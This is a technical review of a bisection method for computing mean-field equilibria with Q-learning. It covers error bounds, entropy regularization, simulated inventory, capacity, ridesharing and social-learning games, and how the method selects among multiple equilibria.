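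These guarantees require the error bounds to hold in every round. If the bound on the Q-table fails with probability at most ε_H in any round, and the bound on the simulation with probability at most ε_K, then all of them hold in T rounds with probability at least

1 − T(ε_H + ε_K).

The rounds need not be independent, but each bound must hold given everything observed before the search chose m. For 15 rounds and an overall failure probability of 1 per cent, the two probabilities must add up to at most 0.00067 per round. If the population draws are independent, a standard bound requires only about 1.5 times as many per round as it would for a single round with a 1 per cent failure probability.

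### What the first version assumed

The February 2025 version bounded the same errors with Lipschitz constants, which are fixed limits on how much one quantity changes when another does. In that version,

e = C_M(η_K + C_s C_Q η_H).

C_Q bounds how much the policy changes per unit of error in the Q-table, C_s bounds how much the invariant distribution changes per unit of policy error, and C_M bounds how much M changes per unit of distribution error.

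With finitely many actions, the learner always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so C_Q generally does not exist. At m = 0.599 in the entry game, entering is better by 0.001, so errors of just over 0.0005 in the two Q-values can switch everyone from entering to staying out. C_Q would have to be about 2,000 there and about 200,000 at m = 0.59999, and the required value grows without limit as m approaches 0.6.

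The revision replaces C_Q with 1/λ, which works in every game with finitely many actions. It also replaces the other constants with the functions ω_I and ω_M, which only have to go to zero.

The first version also stated a bound without the factor T for any search that reaches a point with |f̂(m)| ≤ δ. That bound is correct for a point chosen before the final samples are drawn, but too optimistic for a search that stops at the first small measured residual, because such a search favours points where sampling error makes the residual look small. If each evaluation of a bad point independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a falsely small residual, a search that tries 100 bad points has a 63 per cent chance of stopping at one of them. The analyst can avoid the problem by using the union bound or by evaluating the chosen point again with new samples.

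### The conflict over λ

A small λ keeps the regularized game close to the original one, but it also magnifies errors in the Q-values. The table shows this for the entry game with β = 0.9, assuming that these errors fall with the square root of the sample size.

| λ | Payoff loss from regularization | η_H needed for a policy error of 0.01 | Relative amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 1 |
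| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.00001 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00016 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Reducing the payoff loss by a factor of about a thousand therefore takes a million times as much data. For β = 0.95 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the sample bound for ordinary Q-learning at η_H = 0.000001 is around 10^17 samples per state-action pair, which is too many to collect in practice.

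An analyst can shrink both errors by lowering λ as the data grow. If λ is proportional to N^(−1/4) for N samples, the policy error and the bound on the payoff loss both fall at that rate, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data.

The conflict is less severe if the analyst only needs the equilibrium value of m. In the entry game, errors of up to η_H in two Q-values change the apparent advantage of entering by at most 2η_H, which is equivalent to moving the threshold of 0.6 by the same amount. If the population simulation is accurate, f̂ can therefore have the wrong sign only within 2η_H of the equilibrium, whatever λ is. A smaller λ makes the policy more sensitive but also makes f steeper, and the two effects offset each other.

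With λ = 0.0001 and η_H = 0.001, for example, the search finds m to within about 0.002. But the learned advantage of entering can be off by 20 times λ, so under the learned policy, almost everyone or almost no one may enter. The extra data are needed to find a policy that supports the equilibrium.

Light mentions a case in which the analyst can avoid the conflict. If the best action in the original game beats every alternative by at least some margin g, in every state and at every m, the learner needs no entropy term. It can choose the action with the highest Q-value, and the policy is exactly right once η_H is below g/2. Like the theorem of February 2025, this result covers only games in which players do the same thing at every m.

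When one action's Q-value is clearly the highest in a state, the learned policy there can be accurate even if the bound η_H/λ is uninformative. Suppose that λ = 0.0001, η_H = 0.002 and the best action leads by 0.01. The bound is then 20, although two distributions can never be more than 2 apart. But the learned lead is at least 0.01 − 2 × 0.002 = 0.006, so each worse action has a probability of at most e^(−60). Only states in which actions are nearly tied need very accurate Q-values. The entry game is a bad case because its actions are nearly tied in both states at the equilibrium.

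### Wrong turns

The seventh midpoint of the entry-game search with λ = 0.1 is m = 0.5703, where the true residual is about −0.0034. If the policy is exact and the analyst estimates the share of entrants from K independent draws, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.495/√K. With 10,000 draws, the standard deviation is 0.0049, and the estimated residual f̂ has the wrong sign about one time in four. With 200,000 draws, the number of transitions Light simulates in his inventory experiment, the standard deviation is 0.0011, and the sign is wrong about one time in a thousand.

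A few dozen draws are just as reliable at the first midpoint, where the residual is −0.231. Near the equilibrium, halving the distance to it halves the residual and quadruples the number of draws needed. Light therefore suggests keeping H and K small at first and raising them once the measured residual is small.

A wrong turn can happen only where |f(m)| ≤ e, so m is already within b(e) of an equilibrium. Later wrong turns do not add to this distance. Suppose the errors never exceed e and the search never stops. Every new left end of the interval has f ≤ e, because f̂ was negative there, and every new right end has f ≥ −e. By continuity, |f| ≤ e at the point where the two ends meet. That point is within b(e) of an equilibrium, even though the search may have discarded the interval that contained that equilibrium.

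A tolerance makes the search less likely to move in the wrong direction. With a tolerance of δ = 0.01 and 10,000 draws, the search stops at m = 0.5703 about 90 per cent of the time. It moves in the wrong direction only if the estimated share is too low by more than 0.0134, which happens about once in 300 tries.

Another approach never discards an interval completely. *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018) describes a method that starts with a probability density for the location of the root and updates it after each noisy sign. If the density is uniform, and a sign that is right 75 per cent of the time points to the upper half, the lower half keeps a probability of 25 per cent, so later signs can correct that sign if it was wrong. According to *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017), earlier work proved that the density concentrates on the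 true root exponentially fast.

The simplest version of the method assumes that every sign is right with the same probability. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) calls this assumption problematic for root finding and weakens it. The assumption fails in the entry game because the probability that the sign is right falls toward one half as m approaches the equilibrium.

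In mean-field learning, repeating the population simulation averages out its sampling error, but not an error in the learned policy. If a poor Q-table makes the residual positive when it should be negative, more simulations with the same policy will keep giving the wrong sign. The analyst would have to run Q-learning again, preferably for longer.

### Constants that are rarely known

Light's bounds imply that the errors vanish as η_H, η_K and δ go to zero, but they do not give the number of samples an analyst should use. An explicit rate requires a formula for b(r), such as b(r) ≤ C r^α for small r, and bounds on ω_I, ω_M, η_H and η_K. The bounds on η_H and η_K depend on how the learner explores and how quickly the simulated player's state changes. All of these quantities except ω_M usually depend on the unknown payoffs and transition probabilities. The analyst usually cannot check even the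 condition δ ≥ e in Proposition 6.

Explicit constants can also be too pessimistic to use. The routing game in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* has only two states and two actions, and its players' states change quickly, but the paper's bound guarantees a typical error of 1 per cent of the spread in Q-values only after about 2.7 billion updates of each state-action pair.

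## What the numerical tests show

Light's error bounds rarely give a usable number, so his simulations are the main evidence on how the method performs with finite data. He reports results for four games with a single interaction variable and for a two-group savings model with several. He runs the learning algorithm on the inventory, ridesharing and social learning games, but the capacity results come from Algorithm 1, which uses the known model.

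### Inventory competition

Each retailer starts a period with 0 to 9 units in stock and chooses what level to restock to, up to 9. A unit sells for 30, an order of n units costs n², and each unit of unmet demand costs the retailer 2. Baseline demand averages about 3.3 units. All unmet demand moves to other retailers, and β = 0.95.

At each midpoint, Q-learning runs for 1,000 episodes of 100 transitions, so H = 100,000. The learner chooses a random action 90 per cent of the time at first and 5 per cent by the end. The algorithm uses another K = 200,000 transitions to estimate the population. The search stops once the measured residual is at most 0.001. The game has only 55 combinations of stock level and action, but a search with 12 midpoints would use 3.6 million transitions.

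Light finds that the learned inventory distributions are close to the ones he computes from the known model. In both, a higher holding cost makes retailers keep less stock. More customers then find a shop sold out and try another, which raises each retailer's demand. He compares the distributions mostly in plots, so it is hard to tell how large the remaining error is.

Theorem 2 does not cover the learner in this experiment either, as Light points out. The learner uses a constant step size of 0.003 and experience replay, storing the last 500 transitions and basing each update on a random batch of 16. Without replay, 100,000 updates would change each of the 55 table entries about 1,800 times on average, which at this step size would leave 76 per cent of an error common to all entries. Batches of 16 raise the average to about 29,000 changes, which leaves 1.3 per cent of the error.

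The constant step size makes the entries fluctuate by about 10 × √(0.003/2) ≈ 0.4 if the new estimates in each update have a standard deviation of 10, which is plausible when a unit sells for 30. This fluctuation is about 4,000 times λ = 0.0001, so the logit rule behaves almost exactly like an ordinary maximum. The experiment therefore suggests that a standard Q-learner can work well inside the bisection, but it hardly tests the smoothing the proof relies on.

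Light also uses the game to study a platform's fees, this time with the known model. The platform takes a commission of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent of sales revenue and charges a holding fee of 0 to 12 per unit. Algorithm 1 finds the equilibrium for each of the 65 combinations of commission and holding fee. Platform revenue is generally highest when the commission is high and the holding fee is low. This pattern remains if the shortage cost rises from 2 to 10 or the price rises from 30 to 50.

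The low holding fee makes sense because the platform earns up to 21 on every sale and loses money if retailers run out of stock. The commission is high partly because retailers in the model cannot raise their prices or leave the platform. Even at a commission of 70 per cent, they keep ordering because an extra sale gains them 11 (9 in revenue and 2 in avoided shortage cost), while the fifth unit of an order costs only 9.

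### Capacity competition

In the capacity game, average output rises from 6.80 to 10.12 when the demand parameter D increases from 45 to 55. Light proves that output also rises with demand in a version with continuous investment. Bisection evaluates 17 midpoints when D is 45 and 15 when D is 55.

At D = 50, repeated best response enters a cycle between two points. The residual is about 0.70 in absolute value at both, so running the loop longer would not produce even an approximate equilibrium.

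Average output depends heavily on the highest capacity that the model allows. With D = 50, it rises from 8.73 with 40 capacity levels to 11.40 with 80 and 12.32 with 120. Doubling the number of levels from 40 raises output by 2.67, compared with 1.93 for raising D from 45 to 50. The limit has this effect even though only 0.3 per cent of firms are at the top level in the 40-level game. A firm that invests as much as possible is almost as likely to grow as to shrink, so many firms would get large if they could. The limit also makes growth less valuable to firms below it. Light notes that changing the number of levels changes the game, and he uses these runs only to measure speed.

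| Method | Capacity levels | Evaluations | Final residual | Seconds | Seconds per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 40 | 30 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.12 | 0.10 |
| Brent's method | 40 | 23 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.42 | 0.11 |
| Bisection | 80 | 32 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.23 | 0.19 |
| Bisection | 120 | 22 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.65 | 0.30 |

An evaluation means solving one firm's decision problem and computing the invariant distribution at one value of m. The counts include the evaluations at the two ends of the interval.

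Brent's method, like bisection, keeps an interval in which the residual changes sign. It also fits a line or curve through earlier residuals and tries the point where it crosses zero. If that guess looks poor, the method halves the interval instead. Here it needs seven fewer evaluations than bisection and ends with a residual almost 20,000 times smaller.

The two methods' values of m differ by only 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, but their residuals differ by 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the residual has a slope of about 230 at the equilibrium. This is far steeper than the average slope of F over a wider interval would suggest. With 20 investment levels and λ = 0.0001, the graph of F looks like a staircase, and the equilibrium seems to lie on the side of a step. Because the slope there is so steep, bisection needs 28 midpoints to reduce the residual to a few millionths.

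Saving seven evaluations would matter much more in the learning version, where each evaluation takes hundreds of thousands of simulated transitions. But Brent's method uses the size of each residual as well as its sign, so sampling errors could make its estimates much worse. Light compares the two methods only with exact residuals, and his table omits damped updates and fictitious play.

Each timing comes from a single run. The time per evaluation grows roughly in proportion to the number of capacity levels, but it would grow faster in a game where any state can follow any other.

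### Ridesharing

A free driver may receive a request for a trip that takes one, two or three periods. If m is the share of drivers who are free, a free driver gets no request with probability m, and each type of request with probability (1 − m)/3. The one- and two-period trips pay 1 and 1.3. Light compares payoffs of 5 and 10 for the three-period trip, using β = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.0001.

Drivers accept every request when the payoff is 5, but when it is 10, they reject some two-period trips while they wait for a three-period one. This leaves more drivers free, so each free driver is less likely to get a request. Light reports that the learned results closely match those from the known model.

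The game is small enough to solve by hand. With a payoff of 5, half the drivers are free. Each free driver gets a request with probability 1/2, and trips last two periods on average, so there is one busy period for every free one. With a payoff of 10, three quarters of the drivers are free, and they accept only one- and three-period trips. Average earnings per period rise from 0.61 to 0.69, whereas they would have reached 1.03 if everyone had continued to accept every request. (In both versions there is also a degenerate equilibrium in which every driver is free and nobody ever gets a request.)

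In the equilibrium with the higher payoff, rejecting a two-period trip is better than accepting it by only 0.0013, out of a total value of about 13. A small numerical error can change this decision, which may be why drivers in Light's results reject only some of these trips. The search should still find m accurately, because the advantage of rejecting is already 0.04 at m = 0.74. As in the entry game, the equilibrium value of m is easier to learn than the policy.

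The model treats passengers less realistically. Requests per driver equal m(1 − m), which falls from 0.25 to 0.19 as the share of free drivers rises from one half to three quarters. Drivers therefore make a quarter fewer three-period trips after the payoff for those trips doubles. In a real city, having more free drivers would not reduce requests. The experiment illustrates how cherry-picking can leave more drivers idle, but the size of the effect depends on this assumption about requests.

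### Social learning

In the social learning game, players form beliefs about an unknown number θ, which Light sets at 0.4. A belief x is a multiple of 0.05 from 0 to 1, and a player loses 20(θ − x)² per period. The next belief is a weighted average of the player's current belief, the population's average belief m and a noisy private signal about θ.

Players can choose an effort level a from 0 to 5, at a cost of 0.1 per unit. Effort increases the weight on the signal, k = (0.5 + a)/(1.5 + a). The signal's precision, which is one divided by its variance, is 3 without effort and rises by either 5 or 15 with each unit of effort.

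Light uses the same Q-learner as in the inventory game, with K = 200,000 and a tolerance of 0.001. When the amount that effort adds to precision rises from 5 to 15, the variance of beliefs falls from 0.039 to 0.021, while the average belief stays near 0.399.

The model nearly guarantees an accurate average belief. Signals are correct on average, so if everyone makes the same effort, a steady average belief m must satisfy m = (1 − k)m + kθ, which gives m = θ. The February 2025 version gave averages of 0.398 and 0.403. The tolerance alone allows deviations from θ of about this size, since without effort a residual of 0.001 corresponds to an error of about 0.002 in m.

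The variances provide a better test. If effort is constant and the signal has variance v, beliefs have a variance of about

k²v / (1 − 0.16(1 − k)²),

ignoring the grid and the limits at 0 and 1. This gives 0.040 for zero effort, and 0.0205 for one unit of effort that adds 15 to precision. Both are close to what the algorithm learned.

The formula also explains the players' choices. When effort adds only 5 to precision, one unit would raise the variance to 0.046, because players would put more weight on a signal that is still noisy. Three units would reduce it to 0.034, but this would save only 0.12 per period at a cost of 0.3. Players therefore make almost no effort. When effort adds 15, the first unit saves 0.39 and costs 0.1, but a second would save slightly less than it costs.

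The learned equilibrium therefore appears to be correct for this model, though the model is unusual. A player who knew the payoff formula could calculate θ from the payoffs at two different beliefs and would then not need signals.

### Independent tests

Light writes that the simulation code "will be made available in a public repository". As of December 2026, there is no sign of a public release or an independent replication. He lists the parameters in enough detail for others to rebuild the games, as the calculations above illustrate.

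*MFGLib* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source library for comparing methods. It has ready-made games and algorithms, including fictitious play and online mirror descent, which chooses actions according to Q-values summed over all earlier rounds. The listed algorithms do not include bisection over a single interaction variable. The library's games run for a fixed number of periods from a given starting distribution, so bisection for a stationary equilibrium would need changes to work with them.

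In *Bench-MFG*, Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide a closer match, a test suite built for stationary games. They compare eight algorithms, including repeated best response, fictitious play and a particle swarm, which moves a group of candidate policies towards the best ones found so far. Like Cui and Koeppl, they measure exploitability, averaged over several random seeds or randomly generated games. Reporting exploitability for Light's learned policies would quantify the match that his plots show.

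Their results also show that repeated best response does well in some games and poorly in others. In one class of random games with five states, its average exploitability was 1.65, compared with 0.22 for the particle swarm. In a class with 25 states, it averaged less than 0.001, while the particle swarm averaged 3.9. Repeated best response also stayed below 0.001 in one set of games with 400 states. The cycle in the capacity game proves that repeated best response can fail in an economic model, but not that it usually does. Bisection does not apply to most of these random games, because their players respond to many features of the population instead of a single number.

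Magnino and colleagues mostly use exact calculations from a known model. In one game they replace the exact best responses in fictitious play with two deep reinforcement-learning methods, and the final exploitability is similar. They call this test preliminary.

One game in the suite has a single interaction variable, m, which is the share of players who are infected rather than healthy. Each period, players choose how much to socialise, u, between 0 and 1, and receive a payoff of u. A healthy player becomes infected with probability 0.5um. An infected player loses 5 per period and recovers with probability 0.1. The particle swarm gave the best result in this game.

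Bisection should suit this game well. A healthy player does best to socialise fully when m is low and not at all when m is high. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two choices are equally good at m = 0.145/1.9, or about 0.076. The population's response is higher than m below this value and zero above it, so repeated best response overshoots, while bisection converges to 0.076. At that value, healthy players must socialise at an average level of about 0.22 to keep the infected share constant.

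Anyone running this comparison would first have to change the suite's code because it in effect rounds infection probabilities to whole percentages. The rounded probabilities jump as m changes, which violates the continuity condition in Light's theorem.

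## Several equilibria and which one is found

Light's convergence theorems guarantee that bisection reaches some equilibrium, but not a particular one. The entry and capacity games have only one equilibrium, because F is decreasing and can equal m only once. In a game with several equilibria, the one found can depend on the first midpoint of the search. Light names this as an open problem in his conclusion.

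The problem is most serious when an economist predicts the effect of a policy. The economist computes one equilibrium without the policy and one with it, and attributes the difference to the policy. If the two searches find different kinds of equilibrium, much of that difference may come from the search rather than the policy. *Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2019) notes that earlier work mostly studied whichever equilibrium a given algorithm selected, or one with a specific structure, and that predictions often depend on this choice.

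### When a crowd attracts more players

Several equilibria can arise when players want to do what others are doing. Suppose the payoff from entering is now m − c, where c is the cost of entering, instead of 0.6 − m. The payoff from staying out is still 0. A messaging service works like this, since it is more useful when more people have joined.

Without an entropy term, this game has three equilibrium values of m for any c between 0 and 1. If nobody is in the market, entering loses c, so nobody enters, and if everybody is in, entering gains 1 − c, so everybody enters. At m = c players are indifferent, so a share c of them can enter. *A Mean Field Game of Optimal Stopping* (2016) gives a similar example, in which stopping becomes more attractive as more players stop.

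With entropy regularization, the response function is

F(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−(m − c)/λ)),

which increases with m. For λ = 0.1 there are still three equilibria at each of the costs in the table.

| Cost c | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Bisection on [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.004 | 0.584 | 0.988 | 0.004 |
| 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 0.500 |
| 0.45 | 0.012 | 0.416 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

At c = 0.5, the first midpoint, 0.5, is exactly an equilibrium, so bisection stops there. At c = 0.55, the residual at the midpoint is 0.12, so the search keeps the lower half, which contains only the lowest equilibrium. At c = 0.45, the residual is −0.12 and the search converges to the highest equilibrium.

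Now suppose that a subsidy lowers the cost from 0.55 to 0.45. The lowest equilibrium rises from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent participation, and the highest from 98.8 to 99.6 per cent. If the population starts at the old lowest equilibrium and repeatedly best-responds at the new cost, it settles at 1.2 per cent. An economist who runs bisection once at each cost would find the lowest equilibrium at the old cost and the highest at the new one, and would wrongly conclude that the subsidy raises participation from 0.4 to 99.6 per cent.

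### Stable and unstable roots

Because f is never positive at the left end of the interval or negative at the right end, bisection can converge only to a root where f changes from negative to positive, unless a midpoint hits a root exactly. The slope of F cannot exceed 1 at such a root. At the middle equilibrium for c = 0.5, F has a slope of 2.5, so f changes from positive to negative there. If c is even slightly above or below 0.5, bisection finds the lowest or highest equilibrium instead.

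Players also move away from the middle equilibrium. If the share of entrants starts at 0.51 instead of 0.5, repeated best response takes it to 0.525, 0.562, 0.651, 0.818, 0.960 and 0.990. Damping does not prevent this, because it brings the loop's slope closer to 1 but leaves it above 1. If F has a slope below 1 at an equilibrium, the loop converges to it from nearby when the step is small enough. Except when it hits an equilibrium exactly or F's slope there is exactly 1, bisection therefore finds only equilibria that are stable under small enough steps.

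Light's ridesharing game has a degenerate equilibrium at m = 1. When the longest trip pays 5, the game also has an ordinary equilibrium at m = 0.5. Drivers then accept every request for m between 0.5 and 1, and F(m) = 1/(3 − 2m). The slope of F is 2 at the degenerate equilibrium and 0.5 at the ordinary one. The residual m − F(m) is positive just below m = 1, so bisection moves down, away from the degenerate equilibrium.

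If there are several stable equilibria, the choice between them is arbitrary. Corliss studied the general problem in *Which Root Does the Bisection Algorithm Find?* (1977). According to Wikipedia's *Talk:Bisection method*, bisection finds each odd-numbered root with equal probability and the even-numbered roots with probability zero. These probabilities make sense when the roots are in random positions, but in a given game the roots are fixed and the trial points determine which one the search finds. At c = 0.45, a search that tried 0.4 first instead of 0.5 would find a residual of 0.02, keep the lower part of the interval and end at 0.012 instead of 0.996.

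Sampling adds some randomness, and a tolerance can make the search stop at an unstable equilibrium. With c = 0.5, 10,000 independent population draws and a tolerance of 0.01, the search stops at the first midpoint about 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is equally likely to go up or down.

### The lowest and highest equilibria

One kind of prediction does not depend on the search. Let z be a parameter of the game, such as demand or a subsidy, and let F(m,z) be the response function. Suppose that F is continuous in m, takes values in [a,b], and does not fall at any m when z rises from z₁ to z₂. Then neither the lowest nor the highest equilibrium falls.

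The proof uses the residual f(m,z) = m − F(m,z), which is at most zero at a and at least zero at b. Its roots form a non-empty closed set, so there is a lowest and a highest root.

1. Let h be the highest equilibrium under z₁. Raising z can only lower the residual, so f(h,z₂) ≤ f(h,z₁) = 0. Since f(b,z₂) ≥ 0, the intermediate value theorem gives a root of f(m,z₂) between h and b. The highest equilibrium under z₂ is therefore at least h.
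2. Let l be the lowest equilibrium under z₂. Then f(l,z₁) ≥ f(l,z₂) = 0. Since f(a,z₁) ≤ 0, there is a root of f(m,z₁) between a and l. The lowest equilibrium under z₁ is therefore at most l.

This is the core of Light's Proposition 2. He assumes that, at every fixed m, a higher z shifts the long-run population upward, meaning that the share of players above any given level does not fall. He also assumes that M rises with such shifts. The argument applies a theorem from *Comparing Equilibria* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994), whose method allows for large parameter changes and equilibria that do not vary smoothly.

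F need not be monotone in m, but the result says nothing about equilibria in between. In the crowd game, a lower cost raises F everywhere, yet the middle equilibrium falls from 0.584 to 0.416. For a small change in z, an equilibrium moves at the rate

(∂F/∂z)/(1 − ∂F/∂m),

which is negative if F rises with z and its slope in m is above 1.

The extreme equilibria can also jump, and the proposition gives the direction of the change but not its size. With λ = 0.1, the crowd game has three equilibria only if c is between about 0.319 and 0.681. As c falls towards 0.319, the lowest equilibrium rises to 0.113 and merges with the middle one. Below 0.319 both disappear, leaving only the equilibrium near 0.999.

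Acemoglu and Jensen (2015), in *Robust Comparative Statics in Large Dynamic Economies*, prove a similar result for economies in which many different agents respond to one aggregate, such as capital per worker. If a change leads some agents to choose higher actions at any fixed value of the aggregate, and none to choose lower ones, the lowest and highest equilibrium aggregates rise. Individual agents may still end up choosing lower actions because they also respond to the change in the aggregate, but at these two equilibria their responses cannot reverse the overall increase.

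Their result allows several optimal actions, whereas Light's proposition assumes a unique optimal policy. But agents in their model choose their next state directly, as households do when they choose savings. Firms in the capacity game choose an investment that may fail, so Light needs a separate argument for them.

### Capacity and quality competition

Light's Theorem 5 covers both the capacity game and the model of quality competition, in versions with continuous investment and no upper limit on a firm's state. It requires a convex investment cost, a probability δ of losing a unit above 1/2, and operating profits that rise at a constant or increasing rate with the firm's state. It also limits how fast profits and the interaction variable can grow with firms' states. Under these conditions Light proves that:

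- an exact MFE exists;
- the unique best investment does not fall as the firm's state rises;
- the lowest and highest equilibrium values of m do not fall when a parameter makes a higher state more profitable;
- the same holds when firms become more patient.

In the capacity game, a firm with capacity x earns x(D − γm), where m is average output. Higher demand D raises the lowest and highest equilibrium values of m, and a higher γ lowers them.

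To prove this, Light first considers a single firm. At any fixed m, an increase in D makes an extra unit of capacity more valuable, so a firm of any size invests at least as much. Light then compares two populations with the same initial distribution and the same m, one with low demand and one with high. After one period, the high-demand population has at least as many firms above every capacity level. Larger firms also invest at least as much as smaller ones, so this ordering persists from period to period and holds in the long run. F is therefore at least as high under high demand at every m, and Proposition 2 applies.

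The condition on δ stops capacity from growing without limit. An investment succeeds with probability at most 1/2, so each capacity level is at most (1 − δ)/δ times as common as the level below it. With δ = 0.51, this ratio is 0.96.

### When there is only one equilibrium

The same steps show that F cannot increase with m in these two models, because a higher m makes a higher state less profitable. The lowest and highest equilibria therefore coincide, so the prediction about demand is unambiguous.

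Light and Weintraub give a general version of this argument. With one interaction variable, their theorem requires that:

- each m leads to a unique best response and a unique long-run distribution;
- a player in a higher state now is likely to be in a higher state next period;
- a player is less likely to reach a high state when m is higher;
- M rises when players move to higher states.

Suppose there were two equilibria with m₁ < m₂. If both populations start from the same distribution, the one facing m₂ never has more players above any level than the one facing m₁. Its long-run interaction variable is therefore no higher, so m₂ ≤ m₁, which contradicts m₁ < m₂.

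These conditions often hold when players compete. Light and Weintraub apply the theorem to investment in quality, capacity and advertising, and to savings models in which households save less when others save more. But the conditions concern players' best responses, so an economist has to derive them from the payoffs and transitions, which an analyst with only a simulator cannot do. The crowd game fails the third condition because a higher m makes players more likely to enter.

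Strong regularization can also leave only one equilibrium. If λ is at least 0.25, the only regularized equilibrium of the crowd game at c = 0.5 is the middle one, although the original game still has three.

### Searching for the other equilibria

An analyst who suspects several equilibria can evaluate f on a grid and run bisection wherever its sign changes. With the sample sizes Light uses in the inventory game, 21 grid points would take 6.3 million simulated transitions, though the analyst could run them in parallel.

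A scan can also miss two roots that lie close together. At c = 0.3195, the crowd game has equilibria at 0.102, 0.124 and 0.999. On a grid with steps of 0.05, the residual is negative at both 0.10 (−0.0002) and 0.15 (−0.0051), so the scan detects only the highest equilibrium. A finer grid may not help when the residuals are estimated from samples. Between the two lower roots, the residual is at most 0.0005, while the sampling error with 200,000 independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.0007.

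A bound on the slope of F would show where to look more closely. In this game, f changes by at most 1.5 times the change in m, so if the residual at a point has size r, no root lies closer to that point than r/1.5. At 0.15, this excludes roots only within 0.0034, which leaves most of the gap between the grid points unchecked. The analyst rarely knows such a bound, and for λ = 0.0001 it would be about 2,500 instead of 1.5.

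Another approach is to run repeated best response from each end of the interval, a and b. If F is increasing, the two runs lead to the lowest and highest equilibria, as in other games with complementarities. At c = 0.5, each run comes within 0.0001 of its equilibrium in three rounds. These two equilibria are informative even if nobody knows how players learn. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) show in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that, for a broad class of such games, many forms of adaptive learning eventually keep players' choices between the lowest and highest equilibria.

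If F is decreasing in places, damping can restore the monotone movement. Suppose F never falls faster than L per unit of m. With a step size of at most 1/(1 + L), the damped map is increasing, so updates that start at a still climb to the lowest equilibrium. Choosing the step size this way requires knowing L, and a large L slows the search because it requires small steps.

A search from one end can also stop too early. At c = 0.3185 the two lower equilibria no longer exist and the only one left is near m = 0.999, but the residual at m = 0.112 is only −0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, a search from below could stop there and report an equilibrium that does not exist.

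For a policy change, starting from the old equilibrium may be more useful. At c = 0.45, the residual at the old value of 0.004 is negative, so the analyst raises m in small steps until the residual changes sign, and finds an equilibrium at 0.012. This is the nearest equilibrium in the direction the population first responds, as long as no step skips over a pair of roots.

The analyst can also check for other equilibria, with little extra computation, by estimating the slope of F at a known one. At the middle equilibrium for c = 0.5, the analyst can estimate F at 0.45 and 0.55 and divide the difference by 0.1. The result is about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.07 if each estimate uses 10,000 independent draws. If the slope is above 1 at an equilibrium inside the interval, f is positive just below it and negative just above it, so there must be at least one more equilibrium on each side. A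 slope below 1 does not rule out other equilibria.

The slope describes a process in which the population settles completely before players revise their policies. In a real market both happen at the same time, so an equilibrium that passes the test may still be unstable.

### Which equilibrium large finite games approach

A theory of equilibrium selection would explain which equilibrium real players reach. One possible criterion is whether a mean-field equilibrium is a limit of exact equilibria in games with finitely many players. The finite-player guarantees for MFE do not establish this, since an equilibrium can be nearly optimal for players in a large finite population without being close to any exact equilibrium of the finite game.

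Most results concern continuous-time games with a fixed end date. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, compare three rules for selecting an equilibrium in one class of games. The first picks the equilibrium with the lowest cost to a typical player. The second adds a random shock common to all players and lets it shrink to zero. The third lets the number of players go to infinity. The second and third rules select the same equilibria, but the first selects a different one.

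Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, study potential games where the mean-field game may have several equilibria but each finite game with enough players has only one. They prove that the players' average state can converge only to paths that are optimal for a related control problem, which rules out some mean-field equilibria. For almost every initial average, only one path is optimal. In symmetric examples with several optimal paths, the limit is random and each path is equally likely. Cecchin and Dianetti describe the general question as largely open.

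Finite games can also have several equilibria, and when they do, letting the number of players grow may not determine which equilibrium to select. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium for a certain class of mean field games* (2025) gives examples of this and proposes a selection rule based on a particular kind of noise that shrinks to zero.

These results do not apply directly to stationary games, but the crowd game shows how such rules can disagree. It also has a potential, m²/2 − cm plus λ times the entropy of entering with probability m. At c = 0.55, the potential is highest at the lowest equilibrium, 0.004, while players earn most at the highest equilibrium, 0.988. With the subsidy, at c = 0.45, the potential and players' earnings are both highest at 0.996. Neither rule depends on where the population starts, but a subsidised population that starts at 0.004 and adapts step by step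 ends at 0.012.

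## Several interaction variables

In many games, players respond to more than one feature of the population. Households may care about the average wealth of two different groups, and a firm's profit may depend on both the mean and the variance of its rivals' quality. The interaction variable is then a vector m = (m₁, …, m_n) in a box, with one interval for each component. With m fixed, one player's problem is no harder than before, but F(m) is also a vector. An equilibrium is still a root of f(m) = m − F(m), but all n components of f must be zero at the same m, which bisection cannot find.

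### Signs in two dimensions

Suppose half the players are inspectors and half are traders. Each period an inspector decides whether to inspect, and a trader decides whether to cheat. As in the entry game, a player's state records only its last action. Let m₁ be the share of inspectors who inspect and m₂ the share of traders who cheat. Inspecting pays m₂ − 0.3, cheating pays 0.6 − m₁, and doing neither pays 0. With the entropy term, the response function is

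F₁(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−(m₂ − 0.3)/λ)),

F₂(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.6 − m₁)/λ)).

For λ = 0.1, the only equilibrium is approximately (0.656, 0.364). Repeated best response does not find it, because nearby updates spiral away from it, and their distance from it is multiplied by about 2.3 in every round.

A direct extension of bisection can discard the equilibrium. At the centre of the box, (0.5, 0.5), the population's response is (0.88, 0.73). Both residuals are negative, so the method would keep the quarter of the box in which both variables are above 0.5. The equilibrium is outside that quarter. Many traders cheat at the centre because only half the inspectors inspect, and when more inspectors do, the share of traders who cheat falls below 0.5.

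Keeping half the box instead of a quarter does not help. With one variable, one sign is enough because the boundary between the two halves is a single point, but with two variables the boundary is a line, and the sign can change along it. On the line m₁ = 0.5, the first residual is positive if m₂ is below 0.3 and negative if it is above, so one evaluation on the line cannot rule out either half.

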